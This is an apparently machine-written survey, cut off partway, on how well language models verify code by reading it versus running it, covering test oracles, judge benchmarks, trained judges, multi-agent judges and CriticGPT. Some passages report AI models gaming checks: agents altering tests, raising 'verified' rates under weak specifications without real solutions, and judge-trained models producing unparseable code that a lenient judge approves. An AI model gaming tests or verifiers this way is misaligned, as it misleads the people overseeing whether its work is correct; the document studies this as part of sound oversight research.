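# How well models verify code with and without running it

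## What reading code and running code each tell a verifier

Code verification is the task of deciding whether a program does what someone asked of it. Programmers have long done this by reading the program (code review), by running it on chosen inputs (testing), and, far more rarely, by proving a theorem about it. Large language models now do much of the same work, including reviewing changes to software, grading programs that other models wrote, writing tests, and picking one program out of many attempts. Sometimes the model can only read the program, and sometimes it can also run the code in an interpreter and see the result.

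A verifier is any procedure that takes a task and a candidate program and returns a verdict or score on the program's correctness. It can be a set of tests with an interpreter to run them, or a judge, which is a language model that reads the program and answers yes or no. A critic is a language model that describes specific faults, usually for a person or another model to act on.

Much of this research concerns patches, which are sets of changes to the files of an existing code repository. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) separates execution-based methods, which run code and most often run tests, from execution-free methods, which score the patch without running the repository. Running the code can require a separate sandbox for every task, and the resulting signal may be sparse or brittle. Reading takes few resources, but the paper describes it as less reliable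 and sometimes sensitive to the code's style instead of its function. People still want verifiers that only read code because they need neither good test cases nor a working environment, as *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models trained to score code without executing it, points out.

### A median that passes its test

Suppose the specification, the statement of what a correct program must do, is "return the median of a list of numbers." A candidate program returns `sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]`, which sorts the list and takes the element at position half the length, rounded down, counting from zero.

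A test pairs an input with an expected output, which is what a correct program must return. For example, a program meant to find the median might sort a list of n numbers and return the one at index n // 2, counting from 0. It passes a test with input [3,1,2] and expected output 2, because the sorted list is [1,2,3] and index 1 holds 2. But it fails on [1,2,3,4], where it returns 3, the number at index 2. The median of an even number of values is the mean of the middle two, so the expected output is 2.5.

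All the interpreter supplied in that second test was the 3. Nothing about a 3 marks it as a mistake. Somebody, or some model, had to come up with a list of even length and had to know that 2.5 is right. Verification by testing therefore consists of three jobs:

- choosing inputs,
- obtaining the actual output,
- knowing the expected output.

The interpreter does only one of them: it obtains the actual output.

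Inputs need to be chosen carefully, because an even-length list doesn't always expose the bug. On [1,2,2,3], the faulty program correctly returns 2 because the two middle values are equal. Bugs in harder programs can appear only under much narrower conditions. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) found that adding more random inputs is a very inefficient way to check solutions to programming-contest problems, and instead trained a model to search for inputs that distinguish good programs from bad ones.

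A verifier needs the specification to know what output to expect, and specifications leave things out. The Python documentation's *statistics* page defines `median` by the mean of the middle two values, so the median of [1,3,5,7] is 4.0. The same library also offers `median_low` and `median_high`, and the candidate computes the high median, which for an even-length list is the larger of the two middle values. Its output of 3 is therefore wrong for a median but right for a high median. On a Python developers' mailing list in 2019, a contributor signing as Steven argued that whoever does the calculation should choose, since averaging can produce an impossible answer such as 2.35 children. A verifier that rejects the candidate is relying on a good convention about what people mean by "median", which it could not learn by running the code.

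The testing literature calls the source of expected outputs the oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues surveyed 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and observed that researchers had spent nearly four decades automating the choice of inputs while paying far less attention to the oracle. An oracle can come from a formal specification or an earlier version of the program. A few faults, most obviously crashes, need hardly any oracle. But even a crash can mislead a verifier, because an error is sometimes the expected behavior. The median candidate raises an error on an empty list, and so does Python's own `median`. Barr and colleagues write that when there is no other source of oracle information, the last one is a human being. A language model can now fill that role, though it also makes mistakes.

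Running code to get its actual output is the most mechanical of the jobs, but it can fail too. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) treats "execution reliability" as a separate problem, because a check may depend on installed software, resource limits and outside services. An agent that can edit files may also alter the tests. A verifier that can't run the code has to work out the output by reading it. This is easy for one line of Python, but when a loop runs ten thousand times and changes six variables on each pass, one slip in tracking them makes the result wrong.

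### What a finite number of tests can establish

One failing test is enough to show that a program is wrong, provided that the expected output is right. Passing tests are much weaker evidence that a program is correct. Edsger Dijkstra made the classic argument in a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, where he concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His example was the multiplication instruction of his university's computer, which worked with 27-bit numbers and so had 2<sup>54</sup> possible multiplications. At 2<sup>14</sup> multiplications per second, trying each of them once would take 2<sup>40</sup> seconds, or some 30,000 years. Testing only a sample can miss whole classes of critical cases.

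The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that Dijkstra knew his "never" had exceptions. A claim restricted to the tested inputs is safe, and a function with a small finite set of inputs can be tested on all of them, though few programs of interest are that small.

Dijkstra's solution was to stop treating the program as a black box. If its structure shows that success on certain cases implies success on the rest, a few tests and some reasoning can cover every case. This is the strongest argument for reading code. Someone who reads the median candidate sees that it always picks a single element and never averages, so it must be right on every list of odd length and wrong on every list of even length whose middle values differ. A reader would also almost certainly notice an extra line that returned 0 only for lists of exactly 7,919 elements, which tests on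 short lists would never reach. But Dijkstra admitted that the reasoning often becomes excessive, and then bugs remain.

No procedure can decide correctness for all programs, whether it reads the code or runs it. For any program P and input x, we can write a new program that runs P on x, discards the result, and then returns the median of the list it was given. The new program is a correct median function exactly when P stops on x, because otherwise it never returns anything. A procedure that could decide correctness for every median program could therefore decide, for every P and x, whether P stops on x, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Rice's theorem of 1953, which the Qwen Team cites in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), extends the result to every property of program behavior that some programs have and others lack.

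The theorem applies to language models as well as test suites. It still allows a verifier to settle whether particular programs are correct, as a single input did for the median candidate, and it allows methods that sometimes give no answer, such as formal proof. In *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, a submission succeeds only if a proof checker certifies it for all possible inputs. Correct code without a complete proof therefore counts as a failure. A proof also requires a formal specification that captures what the program should do. The RLOps survey reports a finding by Tan that weak specifications let models raise their rate of "verified" programs without implementing the intended solutions.

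### Two kinds of error and two forms of judgment

False acceptance means passing a wrong program, and false rejection means failing a correct one. A verifier that used only the test on [3,1,2] would falsely accept the median candidate. A verifier that used a test demanding 3 on [1,2,3,4] would falsely reject every program that correctly returns 2.5. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it never accepts wrong behavior and complete if it accepts all correct behavior, and say that oracles cannot in general be both. They define these terms against a "ground truth" that nobody can know except in trivial cases. Benchmarks get around this by treating the results of reference tests, which are usually hidden from the model, as the truth, even where those tests are wrong.

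Whether missed bugs or false alarms matter more depends on how the verifier is used. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the automated code reviewer that OpenAI deploys on its own software. For engineers, they accepted some missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a noisy tool. For training a model to write code, they preferred an over-sensitive checker.

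Verifiers also differ in the form of their answer. In pointwise judging, the model scores each candidate separately. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tried several versions, including a score from 1 to 10 after written reasoning and the probability that the model assigns to the word "Correct". In pairwise judging, the model picks the better of two candidates, and *Mind the Gap* ran these comparisons as a knockout tournament. Pointwise scores tend to be coarse, and *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) notes that judges often give different complex solutions the same score. Pairwise judging can force a choice, but both candidates may be wrong.

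A common summary of pointwise scores is the AUC, the probability that a random correct program scores above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 50%. A judge that ranks programs well but gives them all high scores can have a high AUC and still accept far too many incorrect programs.

### Five information conditions

Studies of code verification differ widely in what they show the verifier, so a claim that "models can verify code" means little unless it specifies what the verifier saw. Five conditions cover most of the studies, and they differ in who or what does each of the three jobs.

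| Condition | Choosing inputs | Obtaining the actual output | Knowing the expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code text only | Model | Model, by reasoning | Model, from the task |
| Text with repository access | Model, with surrounding code as a guide | Model, by reasoning | Model, helped by documentation and existing tests |
| Tests visible but not run | Author of the tests | Model, by reasoning | Author of the tests |
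| The model's own tests, run | Model | Interpreter | Model |
| Reference tests, run | Author of the tests | Interpreter | Author of the tests |

The first and last rows differ in who or what does each of the three jobs, so a large difference in accuracy between a judge that reads code and a reference test suite is weak evidence of how much running the code helps. Most of the difference could come from the people who chose the inputs and wrote down the right answers. A cleaner comparison keeps the tests fixed and changes only whether they run. The interpreter contribution is the change in a verifier's accuracy when it gets real execution results instead of no results or the model's own predictions of them.

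*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) belongs in the middle row. Its models learn to predict a program's output and use those predictions to check their own solutions. In one variant, the researchers withheld the tests while the model wrote its solutions, so the tests provided new information during checking. They took the result as a hint that such tests may help verification more than tests the solver has already seen.

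When a model runs its own tests, execution can correct its mistakes about what the code outputs, but not about what the code should output. A model that wrongly believes the median of [1,2,3,4] is 3 will write a test with 3 as the expected output, run a faulty candidate that returns 3, and see it pass.

Verifiers often get repository access and the ability to run code together, which makes it hard to tell how much each helps. Trębacz and colleagues found that a GPT-5 reviewer with both caught more critical issues, with fewer false alarms, than one that saw only the changed lines. The improvement matters in practice, but they report the two additions together, so it can't be attributed to running code alone.

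Reference tests for repository tasks usually come from the project's own history. The Qwen Team's pipeline splits a merged GitHub change into the fix and the accompanying tests, then requires the tests to fail before the fix and pass after it. This shows that the tests distinguish the two versions of the code, but it does not guarantee that the tests match the written task.

### The generation–verification gap

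A verifier's accuracy alone does not show what it is good for. One common use is to let a model write several candidates and keep those that the verifier prefers. The generation–verification gap measures what this buys. For a generator *f* and a verifier *g*, Song and colleagues define it as

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]) - J(f)$$

Here *J* is expected performance, which for programs means the share that are correct; *û<sub>g</sub>* is the score the verifier assigns; and *w* turns scores into weights. The simplest weighting keeps only the candidates above a threshold. The gap is the accuracy of the selected candidates minus the accuracy of candidates taken at random. It is negative when the verifier tends to score wrong answers higher than correct ones.

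Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tie this quantity to the two kinds of error. Imagine drawing candidates until the verifier accepts one. If a share *p* of candidates is correct, and the verifier accepts correct ones at rate *a* and wrong ones at rate *b*, then in the long run the improvement is

$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b} - p$$

If a verifier accepts 90% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones, and the generator is right half the time, 75% of the accepted programs are correct, a gain of 25 points. With a generator that is right 90% of the time, the same verifier adds about 6 points. For a given generator, the final accuracy depends only on the ratio of the verifier's two acceptance rates. Rejecting more correct programs therefore requires more attempts but doesn't change the final accuracy, as long as attempts take little compute and false acceptances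 fall in the same proportion.

The gap thus depends on the generator, the verifier and the task. Song and colleagues found that it is larger with more capable verifiers and smaller with more capable generators. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, none of which involved programming, and found that models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of unrelated models. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports a positive gap on three test sets without a judge, using a majority vote among a model's answers.

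Some papers define the generation-verification gap differently from Song and colleagues. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines it as Pass@K, the share of tasks for which at least one of K candidates is correct, minus the share for which the verifier picks a correct one. Suppose that a random candidate is correct on 40% of tasks, the verifier's pick on 55%, and at least one of ten candidates on 80%. The gap is then 15 points by Song's definition (55 minus 40) and 25 by Saad-Falcon's (80 minus 55). A better verifier widens the gap by Song's definition and narrows it by Saad-Falcon's. Saad-Falcon's gap measures how much a perfect selector would improve on the verifier, which can be a large amount. According to *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, a perfect selector over the pooled attempts of all systems on the Terminal-Bench V2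 leaderboard, a ranking of agents on command-line tasks, would solve 98.9% of the tasks.

### Why the source of the gap matters for oversight

This gap matters for scalable oversight as well as for choosing better programs. Scalable oversight is the problem of how people can give useful feedback on work that they find hard to evaluate, and *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) gives the correctness of code as one example. The paper proposes training models to assist the evaluators, on the assumption that judging the assistance is easier than judging the work. For instance, confirming a bug that somebody has pointed out is easier than finding it. In a talk on OpenAI's reviewer, Trębacz said the aim was to keep people's ability to verify code growing as fast as AI's ability to produce it.

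Researchers disagree about whether checking code is still easier than writing it. Trębacz and colleagues argue that generating a correct change takes a broad search, while refuting a bad one usually takes a few targeted checks. The Qwen Team holds that for coding agents, reliable verification has become the harder problem. Separating refuting from confirming resolves much of the disagreement. A single counterexample refutes a program, but confirming that it does what its user wanted means covering untested inputs and unwritten requirements.

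An interpreter gives a model facts about a program's behavior that the model did not have to work out. Nothing similar exists for a legal argument, a research plan or a forecast, and some code is too dangerous or awkward to run. If models verify code well mainly because they can run it, their record on code is a poor guide to how well they would verify in these cases. The record is a better guide, though still no guarantee, if they verify code by reading it. Evidence from outside programming is mixed. Lu and colleagues found clear gains on mathematical and logical problems from judges that relied only on written reasoning, while Song and colleagues found that most models could not improve their own answers on information-retrieval tasks by checking them.

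## Judging correctness from the code text alone

A judge that sees only a task and a candidate program has to do all three jobs of testing by reasoning. The published accuracy of such judges ranges from below chance to above 95%, and much of that spread comes from how researchers ask the question and whose programs they use.

### Setting up a judge

The prompt contains the task description, one or more candidate answers and an instruction to judge. In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 26 judges on pairs of answers to programming tasks. They told general-purpose models to solve the task first and then compare the candidates with their own solution. A judge that misunderstands the task will therefore compare both candidates with a wrong solution.

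Twelve judges were, on average, slightly more accurate when the prompt included the comments and explanation that came with the code. Their accuracy was 71.4% with the full answer, 70.3% without the explanation, and 69.3% without the explanation or comments. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, was more accurate without the explanation (82.0%) than with the full answer (80.6%).

The order of the candidates matters more. Some judges favor whichever candidate comes second, and swapping the two changed accuracy by up to 14 points. Jiang and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the results, so a judge that always picks the second candidate scores exactly 50%. Averaging keeps the choice of order from skewing the published score, but the bias still affects anyone who asks about a pair only once.

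Pointwise judging has no order effect, but it produces ties. When the judges scored each program separately from 1 to 5, roughly half of the pairs tied. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, scored the correct program higher in 46.1% of pairs, lower in 7.3%, and the same in 46.6%. Its accuracy was therefore 46% if ties count as failures, 69% if they are broken at random, and 86% if they are excluded. Comparing the two programs directly raised its accuracy to 77%, a gain of about 8 points if ties are broken at random, rather than the 31 points implied by counting them as failures. One program in each benchmark pair is always correct, which a judge can't assume in ordinary use.

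To choose among more than two candidate programs, *JURIST* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had the judge compare up to eight random pairs and picked the program with the most wins. Eight comparisons are enough to cover all six pairs of four candidates, but only some of the 28 pairs of eight candidates. A variant in which the judge read all the candidates at once and picked one needed a seventh as many calls and scored almost as well, averaging 57.7% against 58.0% over programs from four generators. According to *Aletheia*, repeated votes by the same judge bring only modest gains and do not make up for weaker training.

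### Executing code by reasoning

Researchers can measure separately how well a model works out what a program returns. CRUXEval (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can predict the output of a short Python function for a given input. GPT-4 answered 81% of these questions correctly when it could write out its reasoning. Developers have since trained models, such as Meta's Code World Model (2025), on execution traces, which record how a program's variables change line by line.

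Predicting outputs is only one of the three jobs. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *MCTS-Judge*, built a judge that does all of them without running anything:

1. GPT-4o reads the task and writes test cases. It then checks each one several times and keeps those that it consistently approves.
2. A second model, the judge, examines the candidate from several angles, such as whether it meets a particular requirement, and reaches a verdict by majority vote and an overall assessment.
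3. The same judge receives some of the test inputs with the expected outputs hidden. It acts as an interpreter, tracking the variables line by line, and predicts what the program returns.
4. If every prediction matches the expected output, the simulated tests count as passed. A line of analysis earns a reward when its verdict agrees with this result.
5. A search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, uses the rewards to decide which lines of analysis to extend and which verdict to return.

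On 100 competition-level tasks from APPS, a collection of Python problems, the method raised the score of a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 41% to 80%. Examining the code from several angles and taking a majority vote raised it to 54%. Tree search with rewards based on the model's agreement with itself or its self-assessment raised it to 65%, and replacing those rewards with simulated execution raised it to 78%. Changing how the search picks its next step added the last two points.

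The 13-point gain from simulated execution suggests that tracing particular inputs catches errors that a general reading misses. But the simulated tests also gave the judge expected outputs from GPT-4o, a stronger model, so tracing may not account for all of the gain. In the main experiments, the judges were also given a correct reference program. Without that program, a version built on Llama 3.1 8B did equally well on APPS but lost five to six points on two other benchmarks. The 80% figure comes from 100 tasks, so its margin of error is about eight points either way. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that open models often fail to execute code accurately line by line.

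### Choosing the correct program in a pair

*CodeJudgeBench* is harder than earlier tests because strong models wrote its wrong answers. Jiang and colleagues had models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 1,055 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, a growing collection. A program counted as good if it passed every unit test and bad if it failed any. The benchmark has 5,352 pairs, each with one good and one bad answer: 2,103 pairs of solutions, 2,409 pairs of attempted repairs to a faulty program, and 840 pairs of tests, where the judge must say which expected output is right.

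The table gives accuracy in percent on the pairs of solutions. The first four judges are reasoning models, which write long analyses before answering.

| Judge | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9 | 90.0 | 62.2 | 82.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 98.6 | 88.5 | 56.3 | 79.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.1 | 89.7 | 49.3 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.5 | 78.1 | 47.8 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.6 | 61.8 | 43.9 | 58.3 |
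| Self-Taught 70B | 72.1 | 60.6 | 42.9 | 57.4 |

Judges that did not reason at length averaged below 60% over the three tasks, not far from guessing. Self-Taught 70B, which Meta trained specifically as a judge, did clearly worse than a general reasoning model about a ninth of its size. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their absolute scores are a poor guide to how well the best judges of late 2026 perform.

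Low scores in the "hard" column are partly a result of the sorting, because Jiang and colleagues defined difficulty by how many of the strongest judges got a pair right. The column does show that judges share mistakes. If each judge erred on its own random selection of pairs, a weak one like Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score about the same on hard pairs as on the others. Its score fell from 73% on easy pairs to 44% on hard ones, so a majority vote among several judges would leave many of these errors in place.

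Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the programs. With only code in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 90% of the pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but 73% of those it wrote itself. Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy fell by nearly the same amount, from 87% to 69%. This suggests that Gemini's wrong programs were harder to tell from its right ones, rather than that Gemini was blind to its own mistakes. If a fixed judge is used to supervise stronger programmers, its accuracy on weaker models' errors will therefore overstate how well it catches the stronger models' errors.

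The pairs of tests contain no program, so they come closest to testing only whether a judge knows the expected output. Most judges scored lowest on these pairs, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 53%. An interpreter would not have helped much unless the judge first wrote a correct solution to run.

### Training a judge that never runs code

Reasoning models beat the others on *CodeJudgeBench*, but they are also newer and differ in many other ways. *Aletheia* comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. Its judges must pick the correct program from a list of two to five, all written by the same generator. Exactly one program in each list passes every test, so random choice succeeds 32% of the time. *Aletheia* trained models of three sizes on easy lists, where each wrong program passed at most half of its tests, and varied one part of the training at a time.

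Raising the limit on reasoning during training from about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens (word fragments) increased the 14-billion-parameter judge's average score on four test sets from 63% to 81%. The 1.5-billion-parameter judge's score rose only from 38% to 44%. Small judges benefited more from on-policy training, which means learning from answers the current version of the judge has just written instead of from a fixed collection. Removing it lowered the smallest judge's score by 23 points and the largest judge's by less than 7. Learning from wrong verdicts as well as right ones added around 13 points at every size.

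Across the four test sets, the best 14-billion-parameter trained judge was least accurate when the wrong programs were nearly correct. It scored 88% on new problems of the kind it had trained on, and 84% both when stronger models wrote the programs and when the researchers altered programs to exploit known biases of judges. It scored 67% on lists in which the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of their tests. Once the generator is good, a judge will mostly be given nearly correct programs like these.

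JURIST tackles a related problem. Old contest problems with known results are plentiful, but they are easier than new ones, and weaker models wrote the sample solutions. Qin and colleagues kept the old examples and learned a weight α for each group of them, based on whether it helped on a small set of recent, harder problems. For plain gradient descent, and with one weight per example for simplicity, the weight of example *i* moves in proportion to

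$$-\frac{\partial L_{\text{recent}}}{\partial \alpha_i} = \beta\,\langle g_i,\; g_{\text{recent}}\rangle$$

where β is the learning rate, *g<sub>i</sub>* is the direction in parameter space that most increases the judge's loss on example *i*, and *g*<sub>recent</sub> is the corresponding direction for the recent set. If the two point the same way, learning from the example also helps on recent problems, and its weight rises. Weighting raised accuracy on hard problems from 69.0% to 71.6% over ten runs, while simply adding the recent examples to the training data did not help.

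The resulting judge has only 1.7 billion parameters. For each of 131 LiveCodeBench problems, it chose among four programs written by a DeepSeek model, and it picked a correct one for 84.7% of the problems. Choosing at random would have scored 76.0%, and a perfect judge would have scored 87.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, using the same voting procedure, reached 86.3% at 463 times the cost.

Most of that 84.7% reflects the generator's skill. All four programs were correct on 63.4% of the problems, so any choice would do, and all four were wrong on another 13%. That leaves about 31 problems where judgment could matter. JURIST picked a correct program on 90.2% of these, compared with 83.8% for DeepSeek GRM, a larger general-purpose judge, and 53.2% for random choice. On the hard problems among them, it picked a correct program 95.9% of the time, or on about 23 out of 24. This is impressive for reading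 alone, but the sample is small. Over the whole test, JURIST and Claude Sonnet 4.6 differ by two problems, and JURIST gets two fewer right when it answers without writing any reasoning.

Both *Aletheia* and JURIST took their training labels from executed tests, so their judges do without running code only when judging. How much this weakens a comparison between reading and running code depends on the experiment's design.

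### Yes-or-no verdicts

A model that can pick the better of two programs may still be unable to tell whether a single program is correct. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) asked eight models whether each of 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions was correct, without giving them a reference solution. They first cleaned the benchmark, CoderEval. Of its 460 problems, they removed 59 because the official solution failed the tests and 27 because the tests accepted a program that did nothing useful.

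The best judge was GPT-4-turbo, a 2023 model, so the results are a dated baseline. On Java, it accepted 72% of correct programs and 50% of wrong ones. If half of all candidates are correct, keeping only those it accepts raises the correct share from 50% to just 59%. On Python, it accepted 46% of correct programs and 35% of wrong ones, so the same filtering would raise the share to 57%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python.

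Crupi and colleagues read a sample of the mistakes by all eight models. When a judge accepted a wrong program, it had overlooked a bug in 37% of cases, lacked information about the surrounding code in 32%, and been given an ambiguous description in 27%. When a judge rejected a correct program, it had most often invented a fault. A third of these verdicts criticized statements that weren't in the code or complained of missing features that were there. Running the code helps catch overlooked bugs and can disprove invented faults, but it doesn't clarify an ambiguous description.

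Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, focused on how models reject correct programs. They showed GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash the official solutions to over 700 small Python tasks and asked whether the code met the requirement. On HumanEval, a set of 164 such tasks, the models accepted 52%, 78% and 59% of the solutions respectively. On the other two collections, acceptance rates ranged from 57% to 80%.

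The models did worse when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a corrected program. GPT-4o accepted only 11% of the HumanEval solutions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate fell from 78% to 67% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 59% to 53%. The order of the steps probably explains this apparent conflict with the evidence that reasoning helps judges. The models had to give the verdict before the explanation, so the extra instructions implied that faults were expected without adding any reasoning to base the verdict on.

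Two other prompts put the analysis first. One asked the model to describe what the program should do, describe what the code does, and then compare the two. With this prompt, GPT-4o accepted 85% of the HumanEval solutions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at 78%. On MBPP, another set of short tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash got slightly worse.

Every program in the experiment was a correct solution, so a judge that accepts every program would score 100%. The prompts clearly changed how readily the models accept code, but the experiment cannot show whether the new prompt made GPT-4o better at telling correct code from faulty code. Testing this would require running the same prompts on faulty programs and counting the false acceptances too.

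The labels are also open to dispute. For example, Fetanat (2026) points out in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* that MBPP's task descriptions leave out the function name that the tests require. When he supplied the names, the share of MBPP tasks that one model solved in at least one of 128 attempts rose from 12% to 79%. A judge may sometimes reject an official solution because of a requirement missing from the task description.

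### Judging by appearance

If a judge understands a program, rewriting it without changing its behavior should not change the verdict. Crupi and colleagues tested this on 332 correct programs that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted. They made small edits that preserve behavior, such as renaming a variable or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. GPT-4-turbo reversed its verdict on 21% of the Java programs and 36% of the Python ones.

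Crupi and colleagues also made a version of each program with an artificial bug, and both models rejected at least 88% of these. They take this as a sign of some understanding, but part of the success must come from a general tendency to reject code, since the same models also rejected many of the harmless rewrites. The bugs came from random mechanical edits, which tend to be easier to spot than a capable programmer's mistakes.

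The same study reports a strong bias against code written by people. On a scale where 1 means correct and 0 wrong, GPT-4-turbo's verdicts averaged 0.47 below the test results for human-written Java methods, but above them for programs by language models. However, the human-written methods were the benchmark's official solutions, and the cleaning had removed any that failed their tests, so a judge's only possible error was to rate them too low. GPT-4-turbo did reject 47% of them, compared with 28% of correct Java programs overall, so there may still be a real bias. The gap could also be due to difficulty, because the official solutions cover every problem, including those too hard for the models to solve. The evidence that judges favor their own programs is even weaker, since only GPT-4-turbo did so and the effect was negligible.

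Code's appearance can mislead a judge even about whether the code parses, meaning whether Python can read it as a program. Fetanat repeated an earlier evaluation of three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 421 coding tasks: the original, one trained further with test results as the reward, and one trained further with a judge's verdicts as the reward. In the first evaluation, fewer than 1% of each version's answers failed to parse. In the repeat, the original model's failure rate was unchanged, but 63% of one trained version's answers and 67% of the other's failed to parse. Most of these had an extra or mismatched closing bracket.

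The judge, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, received the task, a reference solution and the answer. It approved 61% of the judge-trained version's answers that did not parse and 83% of those that did. More than half of the programs it approved could not run. Yet the headline score, the share of tasks with at least one approved answer among 32 attempts, fell only from 96.7% to 94.0%. With 128 attempts, the judge approved at least one answer on 96.4% of tasks, but at least one answer passed the tests on only 28.3%.

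The cause of the damage is unknown, and Fetanat does not blame the training method. He also warns that the 28.3% is too low because of the missing function names in MBPP. The judge is an older, lenient model, so these rates should not be applied to current judges. A person skimming the code might also miss an extra bracket, because the intention is clear. A judge that rates the intended program will miss any fault that appears only in the actual one, and only some of those faults are as easy to detect as an extra bracket. Python's parser catches syntax errors like this without running the code. Fetanat recommends reporting the share of answers that parse beside every judge's score. None of the 70,239 answers that failed to parse passed the tests.

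### Splitting the judgment into claims

One response to unreliable verdicts is to divide the work among several agents, so that one agent's mistake does not carry over to the next. Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026), in *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, tested one such framework, MARCH, on pairs of programs from *CodeJudgeBench*. A solver evaluates one program, and a proposer turns the evaluation into a list of claims. A checker assesses each claim against the task and the program without seeing the solver's reasoning. The framework picks the program with more claims that pass this check.

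MARCH chose the correct program in 20.7% of comparisons, while the same underlying model chose correctly in 73.4% when asked directly which program was correct. MARCH scored below the 50% expected from random guessing mostly because of ties, which appear to count as failures. In one part of the experiment, it declared the two programs equally good in 78% to 95% of comparisons.

In the logs, the proposer asked the same questions about both programs in 76.6% of comparisons, and the checker agreed with 80.7% of all the claims it received. A claim such as "the function handles an empty list" could therefore be accepted for both the correct program and the incorrect one, leaving them tied. Aly and colleagues conclude that evidence can distinguish the candidates only if it differs between them. They had the system withhold a verdict whenever the questions were identical, which raised accuracy to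 36.9% on the remaining half of the comparisons. However, the 76.6% figure implies that only 23.4% should have remained, unless the two figures cover different comparisons.

Identical questions can't fully explain the problem, because a test suite also gives every candidate the same inputs. It works because running the programs gives different outputs when they behave differently. MARCH's checker had no such independent evidence. It had to answer each question by rereading the code, and its answer was usually yes. Splitting a judgment into smaller claims helps only if something can check those claims more reliably than the original judge.

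### Reading correctness from activations

All of these methods rely on what the judge writes. The model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes a program, might also contain information about the program's correctness that its verdict doesn't express. Researchers look for this information by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether the program passes its tests.

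A probe that predicts correctness may be detecting something other than an assessment of the code, since short programs, easy problems and the habits of a particular generator all correlate with passing tests. A careful experiment would compare correct and incorrect programs for the same problem, then apply the probe unchanged to another benchmark and another generator.

Results from other fields suggest that probes trained on some kinds of code may not work on others. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to detect errors in models' answers to factual questions, arithmetic and similar tasks. The probes worked on the kind of data they were trained on but mostly failed to transfer to other tasks, except those requiring similar skills. None of the tasks involved programming, so probes for code might transfer better. They would need to in order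 to be useful on code that nobody can run, because the labels used to train them come from running tests on other code.

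## Critics and reviewers that describe the bugs they find

A critic points to a passage in the code and explains what goes wrong there, which gives a person or another program something to check, whereas a judge that only answers "incorrect" leaves someone else to find the bug. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asked ChatGPT for a Python function that opens files only inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's solution tested whether the file's full path starts with `/safedir`. The critic objected that similarly named directories would pass too. Anyone can confirm this with the path `/safedir2/secret.txt`, which starts with `/safedir` but is in a different directory.

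The same critique also included a complaint that the function opens files only for reading, although the task never mentioned writing. Someone has to assess that comment too. Invented faults do more harm, because they take time to disprove, and a person who believes one may damage correct code. Precision is the share of a critic's comments that are right, and recall is the share of the real bugs that it finds. A critic can usually raise its recall by commenting more, so neither number is very informative alone.

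Asking a model for specific faults can reveal bugs that asking for a verdict does not. McAleese and colleagues also trained classifiers to say whether someone had inserted a bug into a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. The classifiers and critics were trained differently, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of asking a different question. But it does show that a model's wrong verdict is weak evidence that a similar model couldn't describe the bug.

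### Training CriticGPT on inserted bugs

The critic in the `/safedir` example is CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review code from ChatGPT conversations. It reads a question and an answer, quotes passages from the answer and attaches a comment to each. It could not run the code, but the human contractors who wrote critiques for comparison could run it and consult reference manuals. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program.

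Training a critic on ordinary code is difficult because the people rating its critiques may not know what it missed. OpenAI solved this by having them insert the bugs themselves:

1. A contractor edits a ChatGPT answer to add a subtle bug, then writes an explanation of it, as if they had caught it in code review. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI did not enforce this strictly.
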